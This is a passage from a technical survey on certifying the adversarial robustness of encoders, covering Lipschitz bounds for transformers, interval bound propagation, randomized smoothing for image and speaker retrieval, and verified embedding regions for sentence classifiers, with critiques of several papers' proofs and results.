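Most text encoders and many image encoders are transformers, which rely on attention layers. An attention layer replaces the vector of each token (a word or piece of a word) with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights come from dot products between tokens, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1.

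*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that softmax has a constant of 1/2, but the dot products multiply the input by itself. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, 10 and −10, and every learned matrix is 1. A tiny change to the first token changes its output by 67 times as much. With 0, 100 and −100, the factor is about 6,700. The factor grows without limit as the tokens get larger, so no single L covers all inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, credits the general proof to Kim and colleagues (2021).

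A finite Lipschitz constant exists if the inputs stay inside a ball, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains. The known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens, according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026). *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that the attention step has a constant of 1 if all its inputs have unit norm. That proof measures a change by its size at the most affected token, so it doesn't directly give a radius in ordinary distance over the whole input.

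Transformers also add each block's input to its output, and the constants of added functions add up, so a block with a constant of 1 becomes a step with a bound of 2. A twelve-layer transformer has 24 such steps, which gives a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Replacing the sum with a weighted average keeps the bound at 1.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes LipsFormer, a redesigned transformer that reweights these additions and replaces the dot products with scaled cosine similarities. Another design computes attention weights from distances between tokens. Its bound does not depend on the size of the inputs, but it still depends on the number of tokens, so the guarantee can weaken for longer requests.

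These designs have mostly helped to stabilise training. Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Text also needs its own measure of distance, because pixel distances don't apply to sentences. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds how much each layer responds to insertions, deletions and substitutions, so that one run of a text classifier can certify its decision against up to a certain number of edits.

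### Pushing a box through the network

A Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of inputs, but a certificate for one screenshot only has to cover inputs near it. Bound propagation considers only these nearby inputs and bounds the output of each layer in turn.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps a lower and an upper bound on every value the network computes. It starts with a range for each pixel, say 0.01 either side of its actual value. At a matrix layer, it multiplies the midpoints of the ranges by the matrix and the half-widths by the absolute values of the matrix's entries. At a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of each range. The final ranges form a box that contains every embedding the permitted changes can produce. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs and needs no special architecture, as long as each operation can be bounded.

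IBP is loose because it treats numbers as independent even when they come from the same input. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, let u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, and let the output be u + ReLU(v). IBP bounds u by 1.2 and ReLU(v) by 0.2, so it bounds the output by 1.4. The true maximum is only 1.2. The output can't reach 1.4 because u is largest when x₂ is 0.6 and v is largest when x₂ is 0.4.

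CROWN, a family of verification methods, reduces this loss by keeping a linear formula in the inputs instead of a plain range. The formulas for u and v are exact, so only the ReLU needs an approximation. When v lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(v) is never above the line 0.5v + 0.1. Substituting this line bounds the output above by 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1, which cannot exceed 1.3. This removes half of IBP's error but takes more computation.

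Every ReLU whose input might be either positive or negative adds slack, so linear bounds also loosen with depth. A newer version, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines and can split an uncertain ReLU into a positive and a negative case. With enough splitting the answer becomes exact, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU it splits.

IBP bounds can loosen even when the layers are orthogonal. If a layer rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide as the original. IBP then passes the whole box to the next layer. After twelve such rotations, the box is 64 times as wide as the original square, although the square itself has turned by 540 degrees and fits its original outline.

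### A certified ranking for image retrieval

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2025) applies IBP to ranked search results. They first published this deterministic method in *Certified Defense for Content Based Image Retrieval* (2023), and the later paper adds a probabilistic one. They certify that no change of up to ε in each pixel can move a chosen image by more than a given number of places in the ranking. This is more flexible than the earlier guarantee by Wu and colleagues, which covers only the top result.

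When the attacker changes the query, the method first uses IBP to find a box that contains all possible query embeddings. It then computes the shortest and longest distances from each gallery image's embedding to points in the box. An image is certain to rank below a chosen candidate if its shortest distance exceeds the candidate's longest. If this holds for 985 of the 1,000 images in the gallery, the candidate can't fall below 15th place.

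Bounding each distance separately gives a weaker guarantee than necessary, because it ignores that all the distances depend on the same query embedding. For q = (1, 0), a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.6, 0.8), separate bounds guarantee that q stays closer to a than to b if each coordinate of q changes by less than 0.1. Checking that the whole box of possible query embeddings lies on a's side of the half-space boundary between a and b gives the same guarantee for changes of less than 0.5.

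The method also covers an attacker who changes the candidates, even all of them at once, each by up to ε per pixel. Because the candidates can then move independently, comparing their distances separately adds no looseness beyond that of the boxes.

With ordinary training, the method certified none of the queries that Kakizaki and colleagues tested. They therefore added a penalty for the gap between IBP's distance bounds and the actual distance. The rest of the objective is standard and places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. The encoder had six layers and produced embeddings with 128 coordinates. They tested it with 1,000 queries and 1,000 candidates from each of three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

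A query counts as certified for the top ten if at least one image of the right class is there and provably stays there.

| Collection | Permitted change per pixel | Top result in the right class, ordinary training | The same, with the penalty | Certified for the top ten, query changed | Certified for the top ten, candidates changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99% | 94% | 66% | 92% |
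| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 89% | 62% | 44% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58% | 18% | 18% | 19% |

For the top result alone, the certified share with a changed query was 15%, 11% and 2%. The loss of accuracy is severe for photographs, where the encoder put the right class first for only 18% of queries. The top 40 results still contained the right class for 97% of CIFAR-10 queries, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, about equally common, so 40 images picked at random would contain the right class more than 98% of the time. The 97% figure therefore doesn't support Kakizaki and colleagues' claim that the loss isn't a practical problem for longer result lists.

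They also tried adversarial training, which trains an encoder on images altered by an attack. This encoder still ranked the right class first for 99% of attacked MNIST queries, yet IBP certified none of them. IBP's failure to certify this encoder is therefore weak evidence that it is easy to attack.

The deterministic method did not scale to VGG, a larger and deeper convolutional network. When Kakizaki and colleagues trained VGG on bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, IBP's bounds were so loose that the penalty dominated training. The trained encoder gave every test image the same embedding, which reduces the penalty to zero but makes retrieval impossible.

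Bound propagation has done better on a threshold decision. In *CERTPHASH*, Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a network to imitate existing perceptual hashes, adding loss terms that tighten the certified bounds. For 100% of images, they certified that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel could stop the image from matching its original hash. For 95%, they also certified that no such change could create a false match with another image. With adversarial training instead, the figures were 0.01% and 0%.

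The first task is easier than ranking because the threshold allows a fixed amount of movement, however many similar images the gallery contains. A function that gave every image the same hash would also score 100% on the first task but would fail the second, so the two figures have to be read together.

### Estimated constants

Measuring L on sample inputs gives only a lower bound, though for a large encoder it is easier than proving an upper bound. The operator runs the encoder on many pairs of inputs and records the largest factor by which any pair's distance grows. The true L may be much larger, so dividing the embedding radius by this estimate gives an input radius that may be too large. For example, if 1,000 pairs show a factor of at most 3, an embedding radius of 0.06 appears to allow input changes of up to 0.02. If one untested pair has a factor of 30, L is at least 30 and the certified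 input radius can be at most 0.002.

Searching for worse pairs improves the estimate, but the estimate is still a lower bound on the constant, so the search can't produce a certificate. It can save effort, because if an operator finds a pair with a factor of 10,000, no proof can give that encoder a useful global constant.

Software that appears to compute the constant can make the same error. The power method, a common way to find a matrix's largest singular value, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, starting from (1, 1), the successive estimates are about 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. If a program stopped at the first estimate in each of twelve such layers, the product would be about 244 instead of 4,096, and the certified radius would be 17 times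 too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the singular value from above, such as Gram iteration, because stopping them early only makes the certified radius smaller.

They also report a demonstration with the certifier by Leino and colleagues that rounded a tiny network's sensitivity to zero. It certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certifier had left uncertified. Even layers designed to have a constant of exactly 1 need checking. Hu and colleagues approximate the matrix exponential during training, which makes their matrices slightly non-orthogonal, and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. A certificate should therefore use an upper bound computed from the final stored matrices.

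Other work assumes a constant without supplying one. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana, 2025) retrieves images without comparing embeddings. For each query, it designs a faint pattern and briefly retrains a classifier to put the patterned query in an extra dummy class. It then adds the same pattern to every stored image and ranks the images by how strongly the classifier assigns them to that class.

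Ghosh and colleagues assume in their lemma that each class score of the retrained classifier has Lipschitz constant L and that the patterned query leads in the dummy class by γ. They also assume a near-null-space condition, meaning that the pattern barely affects the classifier's output for other images unless they are very close to the query. They conclude that the top k results stay the same under any change to the query of size up to γ / 2L.

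The lemma gives no value for L and doesn't quantify "barely", so nobody can calculate a radius from it. The argument also has a gap, because the margin γ shows that the altered query stays in the dummy class, while the ranking compares stored images with each other. If the retrained classifier and the pattern stay fixed, changing the query can't affect that ranking. If the system retrains for the altered query, as the method requires for a new query, the classifier and the pattern can both change, and the lemma doesn't bound by how much.

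In tests with changed brightness and random noise, the method found the original image more reliably than ordinary distance comparisons did. Ghosh and colleagues report that both the method and the ordinary comparisons failed to retrieve the correct neighbours when the perturbations were deliberately chosen.

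## Averaging over random noise to obtain certificates

Randomized smoothing replaces an encoder with an averaged version that has a known Lipschitz constant. For each input, a program makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, embeds them all and averages the embeddings. Smoothing treats the encoder as a black box, so its bound doesn't depend on depth, whereas the interval bounds of Kakizaki and colleagues became useless on a deeper network. The certificate covers only the averaged encoder, not the original.

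Researchers first used smoothing for classifiers, where each noisy copy votes for a label. Wu and colleagues adapted it to nearest-item retrieval in 2022. Embeddings can't vote, so the method averages them:

*g(x) = the average of f(x + z) over random noise z.*

Here f is the original encoder and g is the smoothed one. The noise z has one value for each pixel value in x, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 makes a screenshot very grainy. This noise only makes sense for inputs that are lists of numbers, such as images and sound recordings, so text needs a different kind of randomness.

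### Why the average moves slowly

The noisy copies of a screenshot x form a cloud centred on x. A slightly altered screenshot x′ has a cloud of the same shape centred on x′, and the two clouds overlap almost completely. The encoder gives a noisy image the same embedding whichever cloud it came from. The overlap therefore contributes equally to both average embeddings, and only the parts outside it can make them differ.

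For normal noise, the share of each cloud outside the overlap is 2Φ(‖x − x′‖ / 2σ) − 1, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Let F be the greatest length that an embedding can have, which is 1 for encoders that scale their output to length one. In the worst case, the encoder gives one vector of length F to the unshared part of one cloud and the opposite vector to the unshared part of the other. This gives the bound

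*‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ 2F × (2Φ(‖x − x′‖ / 2σ) − 1).*

With σ = 0.25 and F = 1, a change of length 0.05 leaves about 8% of each cloud outside the overlap, so the average moves by at most 0.16. The bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels or embedding coordinates. Wu and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved in general. An encoder that takes a single number and outputs F if it is positive and −F if it is negative reaches the bound exactly.

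The bound also implies a Lipschitz constant of √(2/π) × F/σ, or about 0.8F/σ. For σ = 0.25 and F = 1, this is about 3.2, whereas multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds can give thousands or millions.

### From the margin to a radius

RetrievalGuard, the method of Wu and colleagues, combines this bound with the half-margin rule. The margin d is the distance from the smoothed query embedding to the nearest item of a wrong class, minus the distance to the nearest item of the right class. The nearest item stays in the right class as long as the embedding moves by less than d/2. Setting the bound equal to d/2 and solving for the size of the change gives the certified radius

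*r = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/8F).*

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25, F = 1 and d = 0.4, the number in brackets is 0.55. Φ⁻¹(0.55) is about 0.126, so the radius is about 0.063. Within this radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by 16 steps on the 256-level scale, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by a twenty-fourth of a step.

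The radius also can't exceed about 1.35σ. By the triangle inequality, d is at most the distance between the two items, which is at most 2F. The number in brackets is therefore at most 3/4, and Φ⁻¹(3/4) is about 0.674. Reaching this limit would require the two items to point in opposite directions and the query to coincide with one of them. Galleries with many similar items have much smaller margins.

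Wu and colleagues prefer this formula to dividing d/2 by the Lipschitz constant because the curved bound is much tighter for large changes, but the half-margin rule never certifies changes that large. In the example, both calculations give 0.063, and at the ceiling they differ by only 8%. Most of the looseness comes from the half-margin rule, and later methods have reduced it.

### How many encoder runs a certificate needs

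A program can't compute the average over all possible noise, so it estimates it from n noisy copies. Let ĝ(x) be this estimate and k the number of coordinates in the embedding. Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of an error larger than e is at most

*(k + 1) × exp(−3e²n / 8F²).*

Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability α and solving for n gives

*n = 8F² × ln((k + 1)/α) / 3e².*

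For 128 dimensions, F = 1, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.001, the logarithm is ln(129,000), or about 11.77. Multiplying by 8/3 and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 12,600 encoder runs for one embedding.

The number of dimensions has little effect on the number of runs because it appears only inside the logarithm. Even 1,024 dimensions would need only about 14,800 runs. Precision has a much larger effect, since reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 25 times as many runs, about 314,000.

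The program then subtracts the possible error from the measured margin. RetrievalGuard smooths the gallery photographs as well as the query, so each distance in the margin depends on two estimated vectors and can be wrong by up to 2e. The margin is the difference between two distances, so the program subtracts 4e. With e = 0.05, a measured margin of 0.4 becomes 0.2, and the radius falls from 0.063 to 0.031. If the reduced margin is zero or negative, the program abstains.

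This explains why Wu and colleagues had to reject fewer queries when they used more copies. With their settings, the formula subtracts 0.22 from every margin when there are 10,000 copies and 0.068 when there are 100,000. Certifying one photograph with 100,000 copies took about three minutes on one graphics processor.

Their proof has a small gap because it applies the error bound to the right-class photograph that is estimated to be nearest, as if that photograph had been chosen in advance. A photograph may seem nearest because its estimate is wrong, so the failure probability has to cover every photograph in the class. Fixing this requires only a small adjustment, again because the failure probability appears inside a logarithm.

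An operator can avoid the problem by defining the gallery as the stored estimates. The stored vectors are then exact, and only the query's average is uncertain. A single error bound on that average covers its distance to every stored vector, so the program subtracts 2e instead of 4e. In the example, the radius becomes 0.047.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) applies smoothing to classifiers that learn a new class from one or a few examples. The classifier averages the embeddings of each class's examples into one vector, called a prototype, and assigns a query to the class with the nearest prototype. The help desk could create each team's vector this way from a handful of that team's past requests.

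They divide the exact distance to the boundary between two prototypes, rather than half the margin, by the same Lipschitz constant that Wu and colleagues use. Suppose the prototypes are a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and a screenshot's original embedding is (1, 0). Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, so let the smoothed embedding be (0.8, 0). With σ = 0.25, RetrievalGuard's formula gives a radius of 0.035. The distance from (0.8, 0) to the boundary is 0.57, and dividing it by the Lipschitz constant, 3.2, gives a radius of 0.18, which is five times as large.

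In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues improve the radius slightly by bounding a single number instead of the movement of a whole vector. They measure how far the smoothed embedding extends in the direction from b to a. This value, s, is also the embedding's distance to the boundary when the prototypes have unit length. It lies between −1 and 1, so φ = (1 + s)/2 lies between 0 and 1.

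For any quantity between 0 and 1, averaging over normal noise has a useful effect. If p is the average, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ‖x − x′‖/σ when the input changes. The decision between a and b flips when φ = 1/2, where Φ⁻¹ is zero, so the radius is

*r = σ Φ⁻¹(φ).*

In the example, s is 0.57 and φ is 0.78, which gives a radius of 0.20. For small s, this formula gives almost the same result as that of Pautov and colleagues, which would explain why Korzh and colleagues found only a marginal improvement in their experiments.

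Both theorems use only the two prototypes nearest to the smoothed embedding. They can be unsound because the second-nearest prototype doesn't always have the nearest decision boundary. With c = (0.28, −0.96) from the earlier example as a third prototype, the boundary between a and c is only 0.25 from the smoothed embedding. Now suppose the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.6) for every input on one side of a plane through x, and (0.8, −0.6) for every input on the other side. At x, the average is (0.8, 0), and a is the nearest prototype. Moving the input by 0.15 across the plane changes the average to about (0.8, −0.27), and c becomes the nearest. This move is smaller than both supposedly certified radii, 0.18 and 0.20.

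Taking the smallest radius over all rivals, which is 0.08 here by either formula, makes the certificate sound again. The published results may not be far off, because the runner-up usually has the nearest boundary when prototypes are all about equally far apart, as random directions in hundreds of dimensions are. Checking every rival also prevents some needless abstentions, since the algorithm of Korzh and colleagues abstains if it can't determine which of two rivals comes second, even when both are far behind the winner.

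Pautov and colleagues tested their method on 500 images each from CUB-200-2011, which contains bird photographs, and from CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet, which contain small everyday photographs. They set the noise level to σ = 1 and used a network with four convolutional layers to produce embeddings with 512 coordinates. For each image, the program started with 1,000 noisy copies and added more, up to 500,000, until it could determine which prototype was nearest. It abstained on between 1.2% and 3.8% of images.

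They also corrected a bias in the measured distances. Sampling error tends to put an estimated average slightly too far from a prototype, because an error in any sideways direction adds distance. They split the noisy copies into two independent groups and subtracted the prototype from each group's average. The expected dot product of the two resulting vectors is exactly the squared distance from the true average to the prototype.

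### Certifying who is speaking

A speaker-recognition system stores a prototype for each enrolled person and assigns a new recording to the nearest one. Korzh and colleagues tested the encoders ECAPA-TDNN and Pyannote on VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from thousands of people. By default, they enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each and tested on three-second recordings from 118 speakers. Without smoothing, ECAPA-TDNN identified 95.0% of speakers correctly and Pyannote identified 88.3%.

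At the default noise level of σ = 0.01, Korzh and colleagues certified radii of a few thousandths. A three-second recording at their sampling rate has 48,000 values, so a change of Euclidean length 0.004, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.00002. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, this is less than the smallest step in 16-bit audio. The smoothed system withstood attacks that made much larger changes than they could certify, though they point out that stronger attacks might narrow the gap.

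The failure probability is a bigger problem. The algorithm estimates the distance to each speaker separately and allows each estimate to fail with probability α. For K speakers, Korzh and colleagues bound the overall failure probability by 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1). With their default α of 0.001 and 1,118 speakers, this is about 0.67. The true failure rate is probably far lower, because each estimate is conservative, but the proof only guarantees the 0.67 bound. Lowering the bound to 0.001 requires an α of about one in a million, which takes roughly twice as many noisy copies. This should be practical, as Korzh and colleagues found that the results barely depended on α.

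They also compared their method with ordinary smoothing of a classifier over a fixed list of speakers, which gave larger certified radii. But prototypes let the system enrol a new speaker from a few recordings, without class probabilities from a trained classifier.

Korzh and colleagues exclude speaker verification, where a system accepts a recording if it is similar enough to one enrolled voice, because their theorem needs two prototypes. But the same argument works for a threshold if the score is the average similarity of the noisy copies to the stored vector. Suppose this average is 0.9, the threshold is 0.8 and σ is 0.25. Rescaled from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], the average and threshold become 0.95 and 0.90, so the radius is 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.90)), or about 0.09. The help desk could use this for its rule about sending drafts without review.

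### Feature-Space Smoothing

*Feature-Space Smoothing* bounds a different quantity, the cosine between the original embedding of the unchanged input and the smoothed embedding of the changed one. The program embeds the input without noise, then embeds many noisy copies and averages their cosines with the noiseless embedding. The paper defines a robustness score S = (1 + m)/2, where m is this average, so S lies between 0 and 1.

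The same rule about averages between 0 and 1 now applies. If the input changes by at most ε, Φ⁻¹ of the score falls by at most ε/σ. Converting the score back to a cosine gives

*cosine ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.*

This argument bounds the dot product of the two embeddings. A positive bound also holds for their cosine, because the smoothed embedding has length at most one and dividing by that length can only raise a positive value. With an average cosine of 0.8 and σ = 0.25, the bound is 0.62 for a change of 0.1 and falls to 0.5 at a change of about 0.15.

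The step to image-text retrieval combines this bound with the cosine condition for keeping the top item. Let γ be the cosine that the altered embedding must exceed to keep the winning caption ahead of every rival. The certified radius is

*r = σ × (Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)).*

For the prototypes a and b, γ is about 0.71. The original embedding is (1, 0) and the smoothed one is (0.8, 0), so m is 0.8, S is 0.9 and the radius is 0.057. The formula of Korzh and colleagues gives 0.20 for the same two items. The first radius is smaller because a bound on the cosine must account for movement in every direction, including directions parallel to the boundary, which can't change the decision. However, S doesn't depend on the captions, so the operator can estimate it once and use it with any list. The method also checks every rival, which avoids the mistake with the runner-up.

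Large image encoders perform poorly on very noisy images, and retraining them takes a lot of compute. *Feature-Space Smoothing* therefore leaves the encoder unchanged and adds two small networks. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans each noisy copy before it enters the encoder. A mapper then adjusts the embedding to bring it closer to the noiseless one. The theorem still applies because the denoiser, encoder and mapper together count as a single encoder.

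The paper tested three encoders that place images and texts in one space: CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. It trained the added networks on 5,000 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. It then tested on 2,500 other photographs from the same classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows the average radius within which the cosine is certain to stay above 0.5.

| Encoder | σ = 0.25, encoder alone | σ = 0.25, with added networks | σ = 0.5, encoder alone | σ = 0.5, with added networks |
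|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Doubling the noise barely helped the encoders alone and nearly eliminated EVA-CLIP's radius. With the added networks, doubling the noise increased the radius by about half or more.

A cosine above 0.5 doesn't guarantee any particular decision, so the paper also certified classification among the 50 classes, using a small trained output layer.

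| Encoder with added networks, σ = 0.5 | Correct without smoothing | Correct with smoothing | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 97.7% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 96.6% | 86.4% | 71.3% | 57.3% |

Ordinary smoothing, which takes a vote over the classes predicted for noisy copies of the input, certified shares within four percentage points of these, so bounding the embedding instead of the votes loses little for classification.

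The paper computes its own radii from the estimated score and describes no correction for sampling error, although it uses a lower confidence bound for ordinary smoothing. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, would lower the score by about 0.019 for 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001. For SigLIP 2 at σ = 0.25, that would cut a typical radius from about 0.30 to 0.25. A bound that uses the measured spread of the cosines could shrink the radius less. Without any correction, the radii are estimates, and the guarantee has no stated failure probability.

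Some retrieval results are also hard to reconcile with the cosine results. At σ = 0.25, none of the ImageNet photographs had a cosine bound above 0.5 for changes of length 0.5, even with the added networks. Yet the paper reports that SigLIP 2's top caption was correct and certified at that radius for 16.0% of photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned images. A bound of 0.5 or less can certify the top caption only if the embedding is at least 60 degrees from the nearest boundary, which is implausible when many captions are similar. This doesn't prove an error, because the photographs come from different collections, but the retrieval radii are worth checking independently.

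### How much noise to add

Doubling σ would double every radius if the margins stayed the same, but adding more noise also shrinks the margins. The noisy copies of different inputs look more alike, so their average embeddings move closer together.

The noise is far larger than the changes being certified. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.25 typically has a total length of about 97, more than 1,500 times the radius of 0.063 in the earlier example. Wu and colleagues point out that noisy images hardly overlap with the natural photographs that encoders usually train on. They therefore trained a second encoder on noisy photographs, and it did better than the ordinary one at every noise level.

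Their main experiment used photographs from 1,000 product classes absent from training, with σ set to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With little noise, many queries kept a correct result within a small radius, but no radius could exceed 1.35σ, which is 0.135 when σ is 0.1. With more noise, some queries had larger radii, but fewer queries had a correct result even without an attack. Embeddings with more coordinates were also more robust, which they attribute to larger margins between different products.

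*Feature-Space Smoothing* measures the same trade-off in caption retrieval. A COCO photograph counts only if its top caption is correct, and all results include the denoiser and mapper. Without smoothing, CLIP chose a correct caption for 56.1% of photographs and SigLIP 2 for 67.7%.

| Encoder | σ | Correct with smoothing | Certified at radius 0.125 | Certified at radius 0.25 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
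| CLIP | 0.125 | 51.9% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 0.068 |
| CLIP | 0.25 | 45.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 0.100 |
| CLIP | 0.5 | 26.8% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 0.035 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.125 | 65.4% | 32.4% | 29.2% | 0.115 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 60.1% | 27.3% | 20.6% | 0.141 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.5 | 43.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% | 0.103 |

Noise of σ = 0.5 was worse than σ = 0.25 in every column. The choice between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.125 depends on the goal, since σ = 0.25 gave the larger average radius but σ = 0.125 kept more captions correct and certified at least as many at both radii shown. Classification, which has larger margins, tolerated σ = 0.5 well, so an operator has to choose σ by testing it on the gallery the system will use.

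In the speaker experiments, smoothing also made the encoders less accurate. Korzh and colleagues report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. At σ = 0.01, smoothing raised it from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for Pyannote. These rates are still low, but the certificates cover only tiny changes to the input.

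### The original encoder has no certificate

A very fragile encoder can still have a smoothed version with a large certified radius. Suppose an encoder outputs −1 for numbers between 0.01 and 0.02 and 1 for all others. At an input of 0, a change of 0.01 flips its output. With σ = 0.25, only about 1.6% of noisy copies of that input fall in that interval, so the average output is about 0.97. The formula of Korzh and colleagues then certifies that the smoothed decision stays the same for input changes of up to about 0.54.

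The certificates apply to the help desk's answers only if the live system also uses smoothed embeddings, with the same σ, denoiser and mapper, instead of the original encoder. Even then, the theorem is about the exact average, while the live system uses an estimate. If the help desk averages only a few noisy copies to save time, sampling error could change the answer for an altered screenshot even when the exact average would have kept the decision.

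*Feature-Space Smoothing* shows how much a fast defence can differ from a certified system. The paper applied smoothing to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, using eight noisy copies of each image. This took 0.89 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 for a single copy. Under the FOA attack, classification accuracy rose from 3.8% to 87.2%.

Those results are measurements and do not certify LLaVA's answers. Eight copies are far too few for a useful confidence bound. The attack could also change every pixel value by 16/255, which gives a Euclidean length of about 24 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The average certified radii for the three encoders were much smaller, all below 0.6 for the cosine and below 1.2 for classification.

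## Certifying boxes and clusters drawn around example inputs

Smoothing works on inputs that are lists of numbers, so it doesn't apply directly to sentences. Some researchers instead collect many example sentences with the same meaning, embed them, enclose the vectors in a geometric shape, and try to prove that every point inside the shape gets the same decision.

For the help desk, an operator could embed 200 past requests about logging in and record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges define a box, also called a hyper-rectangle. If the system sends every point in the box to the accounts team, it will also send that team any future request whose vector falls inside the box, however the request is worded. Other region certificates follow a path between two inputs or cover a space with checked points.

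### Boxes around sentences

In *ANTONIO*, Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) draw such boxes around the embeddings of whole sentences. Their software prepares proofs for a filter that recognises questions like "Are you a robot?", because proposed laws would require chatbots to answer them truthfully. The encoder is too large for current verifiers, so they verify only a small classifier that takes the embedding as input.

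Image verification usually checks a small cube around one input, and every point in that cube is a valid image. But hardly any point in a sentence-embedding space is the embedding of a sentence, so a proof about a cube there can be valid and still cover no sentence except the one at its centre.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between a region and the sentences it represents. To measure it, they generated rewordings of 3,400 questions about whether the speaker is a robot and 989 medical queries, with changes such as typos, dropped words and different tenses. They counted how many rewordings fell inside at least one region. The two-layer classifier received each embedding compressed to 30 numbers. The certified shares in the table come from ERAN, a verifier that computes conservative bounds.

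| Region | Robot questions: regions certified | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical queries: regions certified | Medical queries: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box around all examples, trimmed to exclude other sentences | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| A cube around each sentence, 0.05 either side | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| A cube around each sentence, 0.005 either side | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
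| A box around each sentence and some rewordings of it | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The smallest cubes were nearly always certified but contained almost no rewordings. Wider cubes nearly always failed; in 30 dimensions, a cube ten times as wide has 10³⁰ times the volume. When the examples were split into 50 to 250 clusters with a box drawn around each, at most 4.1% of the boxes were certified. Boxes drawn around a sentence and its rewordings did better than cubes of roughly similar volume because they extend mainly in the directions that rewording moves the vector.

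The shares of rewordings in the table include those inside regions that failed certification. Nearly half of the reworded robot questions fell inside a box in the last row, but ERAN certified only 1.8% of those boxes.

Some of these failures came from ERAN's loose bounds. Marabou, a complete verifier, certified 11.7% of the same robot boxes and 61.6% of the medical ones. Casadio and colleagues then used adversarial training on the worst point they could find in each box, which raised the certified shares to 45.1% and 82.2% and lowered accuracy on test sentences by only about one percentage point. Adding reworded sentences to the training data instead didn't help, and it lowered the medical share to 38.2%. On the adversarially trained medical classifier, α,β-CROWN certified 88.4% of the boxes, so some boxes that Marabou had failed to certify were safe.

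In a later experiment, they counted only rewordings inside certified boxes. Their best classifier reached 70.6% for medical queries and 21.7% for robot questions. But the rewordings they counted appear to be the ones they had drawn the boxes around. That would explain why the figures are so close to the shares of boxes certified, 73.5% and 21.9%. It would also mean that the experiment doesn't show how many new wordings would fall inside the boxes.

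A more dangerous effect of the embedding gap is that a box can contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues tested their certified boxes with 40,270 rewordings of sentences that weren't questions about being a robot. In the worst case, 101 of these, including "You a chump", fell inside a box, and 3 of the 3,400 boxes were affected. None of the medical boxes had this problem. These rates are low, but the test doesn't prove that they hold for other sentences.

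Rewording a sentence can change its meaning. Vicuna, a language model, rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. Two annotators each checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of sentences from the robot collection and judged that 78% and 70%, respectively, kept the right label. A box that has to include a bad rewording stretches towards sentences that should get a different decision.

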